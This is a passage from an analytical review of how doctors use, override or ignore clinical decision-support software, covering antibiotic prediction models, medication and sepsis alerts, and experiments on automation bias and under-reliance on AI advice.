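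This private information may be ordinary. Doctors ask about pain and check urine with a test strip or microscope, and the registers do not contain what they find. The doctors' advantage over the model was greatest where they used these quick tests most. If the software also received the test results, the doctor's judgment might add less.

The model could have prevented some of the doctors' errors at the extremes of predicted risk. Only 27 of the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk had a bacterial infection, compared with 81 of the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk.

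Ribers and Ullrich used this pattern to simulate a division of labour. Patients with a predicted risk below 32 percent wait for the laboratory result, those above 60 percent get an antibiotic immediately, and the doctor decides for those in between. The researchers chose these cut-offs to minimise antibiotic use without reducing the number of infected patients treated at the first visit.

Doctors would keep 53 percent of the decisions, and the rule would reverse 15 percent of the decisions they actually made. Antibiotic use would fall by 8.1 percent, and prescriptions to uninfected patients would fall by 20.3 percent. Rules that relied on the model alone did not improve on the doctors' decisions, even with such detailed data. This division of labour roughly resembles the superoptimal rule, since it uses the doctor's choice only where that choice is most informative, but doctors would not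 have to state an inclination at every consultation.

These gains are simulated and assume that doctors comply. They also come only from patients whose doctors ordered a laboratory test, who may be the harder cases. Although the number of infected patients treated at the first visit stays the same, some who would have received an antibiotic straight away now have to wait. Choosing cut-offs with hindsight can also overstate the gains. An earlier analysis, *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2019), estimated that antibiotic use would fall by 9.6 percent with cut-offs chosen in hindsight, but by 7.4 percent with cut-offs fixed in advance.

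### Skill and willingness to prescribe

Doctors can also disagree with an algorithm because they have different priorities. Every course of antibiotics promotes resistant bacteria, which may harm other people later, and doctors differ in how they weigh this against a few days of one patient's illness. A doctor who withholds an antibiotic from someone with a 50 percent chance of infection may have estimated that chance correctly but given more weight to resistance.

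Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, separate diagnostic skill from willingness to prescribe by comparing the share of infected patients who get an antibiotic at each clinic with the share of uninfected patients who do. Suppose a doctor treats 60 percent of infected patients and 25 percent of uninfected ones. If she becomes more willing to prescribe but no better at diagnosis, both rates will rise, perhaps to 80 and 45 percent. If she becomes better at diagnosis, she can treat more of the infected patients without treating more of the uninfected ones. Each level of skill corresponds to a curve of possible combinations of the two rates, and the doctor's willingness to prescribe determines her position on it. Laboratory results show whether each tested patient was infected, so the researchers can calculate both rates and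 infer skill and willingness from them.

They also distinguish skill in using records from skill in examining patients. A doctor who uses records well will prescribe more often to patients whose age and history put them at higher risk, even when laboratory results are the same. Among patients with the same predicted risk, a doctor who examines them well will prescribe more often to those who turn out to be infected.

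Across 194 clinics, the average doctor prescribed when the chance of infection seemed above about 56 percent, though this threshold varied widely. Doctors relied more on examination than on records, and over a third made little or no use of the patient information in the records. The data can hardly distinguish slight use from none, because both lead to almost the same prescribing in the researchers' model. These findings are compatible with the evidence that doctors have information that is not in the records, since a doctor can read a test strip well and still overlook an 80-year-old patient's two infections last year.

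The researchers used these estimates to compare three policies.

| Simulated policy | All antibiotic prescriptions | Prescriptions to uninfected patients | Infected patients treated at first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see the model's prediction and make full use of it | −25.4% | −44.5% | −13.1% |
| Doctors become less willing to prescribe | −25.4% | −33.1% | −20.4% |
| The model decides high- and low-risk cases | −10.0% | −25.2% | No change |

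For the same overall reduction in prescribing, giving doctors better information leaves fewer infected patients waiting than pressing them to prescribe less. But the size of the reduction in the first row depends on the model of how doctors think. After revising that model, Ribers and Ullrich (2023) concluded that showing doctors the predictions would make prescribing more efficient, but that reducing antibiotic use would also require incentives. They also found that letting an algorithm decide the clearer cases helps partly through better diagnosis and partly by overruling doctors' priorities. A doctor who overrides such an algorithm may therefore be acting on different priorities, without being better informed or mistaken about the patient's condition.

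### Testing whether doctors add information

Patients compared at equal predicted risk can still have different records, and the doctor may simply be using those records better than the model does. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by pairing patients whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible. No algorithm that uses only those inputs could tell apart two patients whose inputs are identical.

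For each pair, a computer decides at random, with equal odds, whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. It repeats this for all the pairs 1,000 times. If doctors know nothing relevant beyond the inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit better than almost all of the shuffled versions, the doctors were probably using information beyond the inputs.

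Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points total based on nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within that time.

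The doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent had one of these bad outcomes. Their decisions were right 55 percent of the time, while admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time. That rule would have admitted 98 percent of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with 99 percent for the doctors.

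The doctors still passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have made them fit the outcomes worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. In the rest, it would have made no difference because the two patients had the same outcome or their doctors had made the same decision. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could have replaced the doctors with the score and lost useful information.

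The test does not measure how useful that information is, and the information is private only in the sense that it is not among the score's nine inputs. For example, the score does not include whether a patient takes anticoagulants, which worsen bleeding. A doctor can ask about this, but another algorithm could often find it in the patient's record.

The test also assumes that the doctor's decision does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful here. Urgent treatment for bleeding counts as a bad outcome, but only patients in hospital can receive it, so admitting someone may make that outcome more likely and make the admission look correct. If an identical patient goes home and the bleeding stops on its own, the discharge looks correct too. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting readmissions, and it is reduced further because specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided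 on urgent treatment. But some of the apparent expertise may still come from how the researchers defined the outcome.

Prescribing and admission records can show that doctors' choices contain information an algorithm lacks, but they seldom show whether a doctor considered a recommendation for a particular patient and rejected it. The Danish doctors never saw the model's predictions, and even at the end of the VHA study, only 17 percent of patients had a CHADS2 score in their own doctor's notes. These records mostly reflect doctors' inclinations, and seeing a recommendation might make their overrides better or worse than those inclinations. A doctor who sees a predicted infection risk of 10 percent might drop a weak suspicion and act only on a strong one, so that the remaining overrides are unusually well informed. Another might override most often when overconfident. To tell these responses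 apart, researchers need to know what the software displayed, what the doctor had intended to do and what the doctor did next.

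## Usage logs: how often advice is declined in deployed systems

Usage logs record what the software displayed and what the clinician clicked next, but rarely what the clinician had planned to do before seeing the advice. Any rate calculated from them depends on whether the denominator is every alert that fired, every recommendation a clinician opened, or every patient the advice could have helped, so the same system can appear well used by one measure and little used by another.

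### Medication alerts

Most of the evidence concerns alerts that appear when a doctor orders a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from the previous two decades. Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, depending on the study.

Rates vary just as widely in other logs, and the systems differ too much for an average to describe any of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, which covers 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, found that physicians accepted between 71 and 78 percent, depending on the type of visit.

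The type of alert matters more than the overall override rate. In one study in the review, Nanji and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judge overrides of outpatient prescribing alerts from 2009 to 2011.

| What the alert concerned | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
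| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. In a different study, conducted in intensive care in 2016 and 2017, a pharmacist approved of 87.5 percent of the overrides of kidney alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the difference between studies probably comes from different patients, different alerts or the criteria that each research team wrote. Several studies in the review found more adverse drug events after overrides that reviewers had judged inappropriate.

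Many systems prompt doctors for a reason when they override an alert. The most common reasons in the review were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. If a doctor promises to monitor "as recommended", the log counts this as an override even though the doctor has agreed to part of the advice. The recorded reason also does not show whether anyone then monitored the patient.

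Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 firings. In 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, and in only 11 that they would order a different dose. In another 182 firings they asked for a reminder at the next visit. In a few typed comments, doctors gave private information, such as that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. In others, they left the matter to another physician.

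When clinicians decline a warning because the patient has tolerated the drug before, the software can often look up that history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4 percent when the patient had not. An alert that took past use into account could at least give these clinicians a more useful warning, since a patient who has had no trouble so far may still bleed after months of treatment.

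### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is clinicians' loss of attention after seeing many alerts, most of them useless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit clinicians learn from false alarms, which leads them to miss the occasional alert that could have prevented harm.

Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without judging the alerts at all. Suppose 5 alerts in every 100 matter. A doctor who reads them all carefully wastes time on 95 and learns that dismissing an alert is nearly always right. Once she dismisses every alert by reflex, 95 percent of her overrides are appropriate, but she misses all five alerts that matter.

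In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, reviewers approved of 96 percent of overrides. But physicians who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored 93 percent, because so few alerts suited the patient. The physicians followed nearly half of the alerts that suited the patient and only 2 percent of those that did not, which is better evidence that they were reading them.

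A high volume of alerts may reduce clinicians' attention even when the alerts are good. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. It also describes an academic medical centre where clinicians saw an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the volume by 75 percent, and acceptance improved. However, removing poor alerts raises the acceptance rate even if nobody reads the remaining ones more carefully. To show that attention had recovered, the centre would need to find that clinicians followed more of the sound alerts than before.

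Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part, and another that fired when an outpatient clinician who was not treating the patient opened the record. Overriding either alert is a correct response to a software fault, so it is not evidence of what the clinician knows about the patient.

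### Sepsis alerts

Logs are more informative when researchers can later check which alerts were right. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, uses machine learning to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alert prompts a clinician to open a page and enter whether the patient has sepsis. The advice is about diagnosis, but a diagnosis of sepsis calls for prompt antibiotics. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the system's use at five American hospitals over two years. Criteria applied to the records afterwards identified 9,805 patients with sepsis. The share of cases that clinicians confirmed depends heavily on which cases are included in the denominator.

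| Denominator | Number | Share that clinicians confirmed as sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with an alert | 31,591 | 34% |
| Patients whose alert a clinician evaluated | 28,243 | 38% |
| Patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician evaluated | about 7,600 | 71% |
| All patients with sepsis | 9,805 | 55% |

Most of the alerts concerned patients who did not meet the criteria for sepsis, so the confirmation rate of 38 percent does not necessarily reflect widespread distrust of the software. By subtraction, clinicians confirmed about a quarter of the alerts for these patients. They clearly distinguished the two groups, though not perfectly. The criteria are also imperfect, because prompt treatment may have prevented the organ damage that would have put some patients in the sepsis group.

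Henry and colleagues then looked at wrong dismissals. They took 2,463 alerts that clinicians had evaluated within three hours, all for patients with sepsis who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, and were more likely to do so when the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms or was severely ill in general, which could have suggested another explanation. These are clinical reasons, even though the dismissals were wrong.

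Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., after adjustment for the patient's condition. This is harder to explain by private information. Patients who arrive at night may differ in ways the records miss, but Henry and colleagues suspect workload, since emergency departments fill up during the day and stay busy into the early morning. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours, as alert fatigue would predict, but those who had recently responded to one were 22 percent more likely to evaluate the next. This could be because practice with the system encourages use or because the same enthusiasts keep responding.

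Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had a median time to the first antibiotic order that was 1.85 hours shorter. Obvious sepsis is easier to confirm and also gets faster treatment, so it is impossible to tell from the log how much of the difference was due to the alert.

Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of TREWS alerts. At one large health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the alerts from another product, the Epic Sepsis Model, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026). The figures are not strictly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from entering an evaluation. But clinicians also had less reason to look at the Epic alerts. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* (Caliman-Sturdza, Gheorghita and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside test in which the Epic model caught a third of sepsis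 cases and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The designers of TREWS designed it to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so that clinicians had something they could verify at the bedside, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022).

### Use over a shift

Physicians may not use a system even when its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models. The trial included 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the software and a parallel unit did not. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but adoption by physicians fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study.

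They also used it less as each shift went on. Every additional hour reduced the odds that a physician would open the software by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 38). At that rate, a physician with a 60 percent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29 percent chance after four hours and about a 10 percent chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but use may also fall later in a shift because physicians are finishing cases whose main decisions have already been made, or because the department is fuller. The decline over the four weeks may have other causes, such as fading novelty or physicians finding that the tool did little for them (patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units). Physicians were also selective about when they used the software, with the odds of use about three times as high for radiology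 consultations.

All of this is non-use, so at most it reflects a guess that the advice would not be worth the time.

### The UTI Smart-Set

None of these logs shows whether patients do better when doctors accept a treatment recommendation. The largest attempt to find out comes from Maccabi, an Israeli health organisation whose doctors use an order form called the UTI Smart-Set for urinary tract infections. The form combines guidelines, the patient's data and machine-learning predictions of which antibiotics the bacteria will resist. In an early count, doctors accepted 21,924 recommendations (63.2 percent) and declined 12,736.

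*AI driven decision support reduces antibiotic mismatches and inappropriate use* (Shapiro Ben David, Romano and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from June 2021 to August 2022. Doctors recorded 171,010 diagnoses and used the tool in 75,630 cases in which they prescribed an antibiotic. They accepted 66 percent of its recommendations, equivalent to about 29 percent of all diagnoses, though some of the other patients will not have needed an antibiotic.

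In 19,287 of the cases, a urine culture showed whether the prescription was a mismatch, meaning that the bacteria resisted the drug. The mismatch rate was 8.9 percent when doctors had followed the recommendation and 14.2 percent when they had not. Doctors in both groups used the tool, so without a comparison to doctors who did not use it, these figures do not establish the title's claim that the tool "reduces" mismatches.

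Doctors are likely to decline advice for patients who are harder to treat, such as those who have had repeated infections or are allergic to the usual drug. Many of these patients carry resistant bacteria and face a higher risk of a mismatch between drug and bacteria whatever the doctor prescribes.

A moderate difference in the mix of patients could produce the whole gap. Straightforward patients might have a 5 percent risk of mismatch and complicated ones a 20 percent risk, whether or not their doctors follow the advice. If complicated patients made up 26 percent of those whose doctors followed the advice and 61 percent of those whose doctors declined it, the mismatch rates would be 8.9 and 14.2 percent. The reported gap is wider among women over 50, whose mismatch rate was 55.6 percent lower when doctors followed the advice. Comparing patients of the same sex and similar age removes some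 differences between the groups, but not differences in allergies or history of infections.

The opposite bias is also possible. Some doctors may have declined because they knew of an earlier resistant infection, and so avoided a mismatch that the recommended drug would have caused. Comparing 8.9 with 14.2 percent does not show how these patients would have done on the recommended drug. Maccabi could partly find out, for many of the declined recommendations, by checking whether the rejected drug would have worked against the bacteria, because laboratories routinely test the bacteria from one sample against several antibiotics.

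Shapiro Ben David and colleagues also report an 80.5 percent reduction in the use of ciprofloxacin (6.4 versus 32.9 percent), a broad antibiotic that stewardship programmes try to limit. If these figures also compare accepted with declined advice, the difference follows partly from how the groups are defined, because doctors who follow software that seldom recommends ciprofloxacin will seldom prescribe it. Caliman-Sturdza and colleagues value the study as evidence of "real behavior change". Showing that would require knowing what the doctors who accepted the advice would have prescribed without it.

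### Agreement between software and doctors

The Maccabi study could judge prescriptions against a laboratory result, but many evaluations have no such standard and instead measure how often the software and doctors choose the same treatment. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 94 physicians in Lima about real cases of bacteria in the blood. In 366 evaluations, the physician's choice matched the software's top recommendation 74.6 percent of the time and one of its four options 96.1 percent of the time. Specialists matched the top recommendation in 81 percent of their evaluations, and other physicians in 66 percent.

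The software may well be good, but the fact that specialists agree with it more does not show that it is. Specialists and software can agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes, and an agreement rate does not distinguish the two.

Suppose a doctor and a program each choose correctly between two drugs in 80 percent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, they agree in 68 percent of cases, and when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time. If the program has instead learned to copy the doctor exactly, they always agree but are right only 80 percent of the time, so the program adds nothing despite the higher agreement rate.

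Advice from deployed software can partly repeat what the doctor already thinks. Mirugwe reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases overall, but in only 53 percent when researchers restricted it to data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures when they suspect infection, so the model's alerts were partly based on their own suspicions. A doctor who took an alert as a second opinion would have been counting her own opinion twice. Guidelines can have a similar effect, since doctors and programs that follow the same guideline will agree even where it is wrong for the patient.

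Disagreements also need independent review. In Lima, members of the research team reviewed the 93 mismatches, sided with the software in 92.5 percent of them, and saw merit in both choices in the rest. One author works for Arkstone, which developed the software. Before reading much into so one-sided a result, I would want the mismatches judged by reviewers who had no part in the study and did not know which choice was the software's. Gómez de la Torre and colleagues also write that the software reduced inappropriate antibiotic use, but the physicians answered the survey in mid-2025 about patients who had fallen ill in 2024, so their answers did not change anyone's treatment.

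### Choosing for real patients

Doctors may also choose differently when their choice determines a real patient's treatment. *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) tested this at a Toronto cancer centre. A radiotherapy plan sets out how much radiation will reach the tumour and the organs around it. For each man with prostate cancer, a specialist made one plan in the usual way and a machine-learning algorithm made another. The algorithm looked for the most similar patients among 99 the centre had already treated, and inferred the new plan from theirs (UHN, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, 2021).

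Oncologists compared the two plans without knowing which was which. For 50 patients, who had already been treated, the comparison was a simulation. For another 50, the centre delivered whichever plan the oncologist chose.

| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made plans that oncologists found acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Cases in which they chose the machine-made plan | 83% | 61% |

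The plans do not seem to have become worse. UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022) reports a talk by Alejandro Berlin, one of the researchers, who said the machine's plan was better in about 80 percent of cases in both phases. When it was better, oncologists chose it 92 percent of the time in the simulation and 71 percent of the time for real patients. Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* quotes the researchers, who attributed the decline mainly to a change in the physicians' "perception and preference".

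The reason for the change in preference is less clear. In Vector Institute's *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer*, McIntosh describes "a hesitancy to accept the AI's plan", but the oncologists did not know which plan was the AI's. The researchers asked them to guess, and Berlin's talk suggests that they tended to attribute the better plan to a human. An oncologist who wanted to avoid the AI's plan but mistook it for the human one would have chosen it. Perhaps real stakes led the oncologists to weigh small risks differently, or to look more closely at details that the measure of plan quality left out.

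The two phases also involved different patients, with seven oncologists in one and nine in the other. With only 50 patients in each phase, the 22-point drop has a margin of error of roughly 17 points either way. Two of the lead researchers, McIntosh and Thomas Purdie, receive royalties from a company for related technology, though a drop in acceptance does not favour that interest. Acceptance later recovered. Berlin said that oncologists chose the machine's plan about 80 percent of the time among more than 100 later patients at the centre, close to the rate in the original simulation.

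## Experiments with written cases

The Toronto oncologists chose the machine's plan less often once a real patient would receive it, which is a reason for caution about any study that uses written cases. Researchers still use written cases because, unlike with usage logs, they can decide whether the advice is right, who sees it and how it looks, and can ask for the doctor's opinion before the advice appears. Many of these experiments concern diagnosis, but as with a treatment recommendation, the doctor must judge how far to let the software change a decision.

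### Two equally accurate signals

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested whether doctors give an AI's output the weight its accuracy warrants. In late 2025, 372 Danish family doctors, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, read six invented cases of possible urinary tract infection. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and said whether they would prescribe an antibiotic. The doctor then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

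The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test that Danish doctors use every day, and told the other group that it came from an AI tool that analysed the patient's records. They told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80 percent (it is positive in 80 percent of infected patients) and a specificity of 60 percent (it is negative in 60 percent of uninfected patients). Since the accuracy was the same, the two groups should have responded the same way.

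The dipstick result changed doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, while the AI result changed them by about 10.9 points, or 41 percent less. In the AI group, 34.1 percent of doctors more or less ignored the result, changing their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. In the dipstick group, 6.7 percent did so.

Bayes' rule shows how far each result should have moved them. Imagine 200 patients, half of them infected.

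| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 80 | 40 |
| Negative result | 20 | 60 |

Of the 120 patients with a positive result, 80 are infected, so a doctor who initially put the chance of infection at 50 percent should raise that estimate by 17 points, to 67 percent. Of the 80 with a negative result, 20 are infected, so the doctor should lower the initial estimate by 25 points, to 25 percent.

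For other starting risks, odds are easier to use. A positive result is twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80 against 40 percent), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as common in infected patients (20 against 60 percent), so it divides the odds by three. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence for every patient, although when the starting risk is low, a positive result can change that risk by as many percentage points or more.

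Huang and colleagues measured the doctors' responses on the odds scale. Their estimates imply the following averages for a doctor who starts at 50 percent.

| | Bayes' rule | Dipstick group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI, they came close after a positive result but adjusted much too little after a negative one, as if the two results were equally strong evidence. Even doctors who used the AI made this mistake. Huang and colleagues think doctors did better with the dipstick because medical training includes a rule of thumb that a negative dipstick helps to rule out infection. Doctors had no such rule for the AI, and giving them the two percentages did not lead them to work one out.

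The mistake affected treatment. After a negative result, doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI, so under-reliance on this tool would lead to more unnecessary antibiotics.

Private information does not explain the difference, because the doctor's first estimate already reflected whatever they had gathered from the case. A doctor could still defend some caution about the AI, because it used the patient's history, and the case description already listed other illnesses and current prescriptions. The doctor might therefore already have known part of the AI's evidence, whereas a dipstick result is entirely new.

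The second half of the experiment makes that defence less convincing. Doctors saw three more patients, each with both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and others that it had not. Doctors in the first group should have given the pair of results less weight, but the results changed both groups' judgements by almost the same amount. In one comparison, adding a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used nearly doubled antibiotic prescribing. If doctors counted the same evidence twice even after being told about the overlap, they probably weren't allowing for a subtler overlap earlier.

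Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national registers and found that the clinics of doctors who ignored the AI performed much like those of doctors who used it, with similar prescribing rates, adherence to guidelines and avoidable hospital admissions. They did, however, use email and video consultations less. In written comments, the doctors who ignored the AI were more likely to express distrust of it or to complain that they could not see how it worked. One called it "a computer program based on data and not clinical practice". The tool was imaginary and not very accurate, and ignoring it had no consequences for the doctors, so the one-third figure might not apply to a product that a clinic had bought and tested.

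### Wrong labels for an invented disease

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found the opposite error. They recruited 241 doctors through an online survey platform for two experiments and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks. Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time, with a fictitious illness called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to an unproven drug for the illness and half as less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

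The labels did not predict recovery, because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups. The drug was equally effective for both groups in the first experiment and ineffective for both in the second. Afterwards, doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
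| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels at first was reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing else about the patients. But they still believed the labels after 60 outcomes that contradicted them. As a result, doctors in the first experiment withheld a useful drug from 44 percent of the patients with the less favourable label.

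In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the AI's error harder to detect. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of the 30 in that group would have recovered on average, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The AI would have seemed right to a doctor who only counted recoveries. To find the error, the doctor had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and untreated patients separately, but the "highly sensitive" group had only about three untreated patients. Errors in real software can go unnoticed in the same way when the treatment it recommends produces good results that seem to confirm its advice.

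That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would have recovered whatever the doctor did. A typical doctor left about 25 patients untreated and could see most of them recover. Doctors still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and more so for the patients the AI had favoured.

All the doctors saw the AI's labels, so the experiments cannot show whether a label from a colleague or a laboratory would have misled them just as much. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell the doctors whether anyone had tested the AI. The doctors may have assumed that someone had, as they usually can with the classifications they use at work.

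### Planted errors

Other researchers have given doctors realistic cases and deliberately made some of the advice wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan, published by Qazi and colleagues in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained errors.

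In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the junction between nerves and muscles. The planted advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal. It cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case.

Physicians who received flawed advice on three of six cases averaged 73.3 percent on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9 percent for those whose advice was always accurate. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had accurate advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. That gap includes both the harm from flawed advice and the benefit of accurate advice, and the trial cannot separate the two effects because it had no group that worked without advice.

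A larger American experiment from 2023, by Jabbour and colleagues, did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. According to Bihorac, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the clinicians would have done better without the software.

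Experience partly protects doctors from wrong algorithmic suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of eardrum photographs, wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians at all, and correct ones still helped them.

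Wrong advice can do as much harm when it appears to come from a person as when it appears to come from an AI. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written entirely by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made the clinicians less accurate under either label. At least some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow bad advice.

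### Explanations and citations

Seeing why software recommends a treatment might help doctors tell good advice from bad. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor for 16 written cases of sepsis. In some cases the doctor had no help. In others the screen showed the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with a list of the patient characteristics that had influenced them most. The suggestions came from the AI Clinician, a treatment rule that the team had learned from the records of 17,083 patients.

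The AI's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with what doctors chose unaided. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the change was 85 millilitres, so the explanation did not add to its influence. Showing doctors the doses other doctors had chosen changed the dose by 70 millilitres, which could have been due to chance. The experiment cannot show whether these changes would have helped patients, because there is no agreed right dose for them.

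Doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who did not. Some doctors commented that the characteristics on the list made no physiological sense. This is a problem for any system whose supposed advantage is finding patterns doctors have not noticed, since doctors are least likely to find those patterns plausible.

Explanations have not reliably protected doctors from bad advice either. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, where explanations did not stop deliberately poor recommendations from misleading doctors. In Jabbour's study, highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore accuracy.

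Citations are a more informative kind of explanation because doctors can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw the assistant's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

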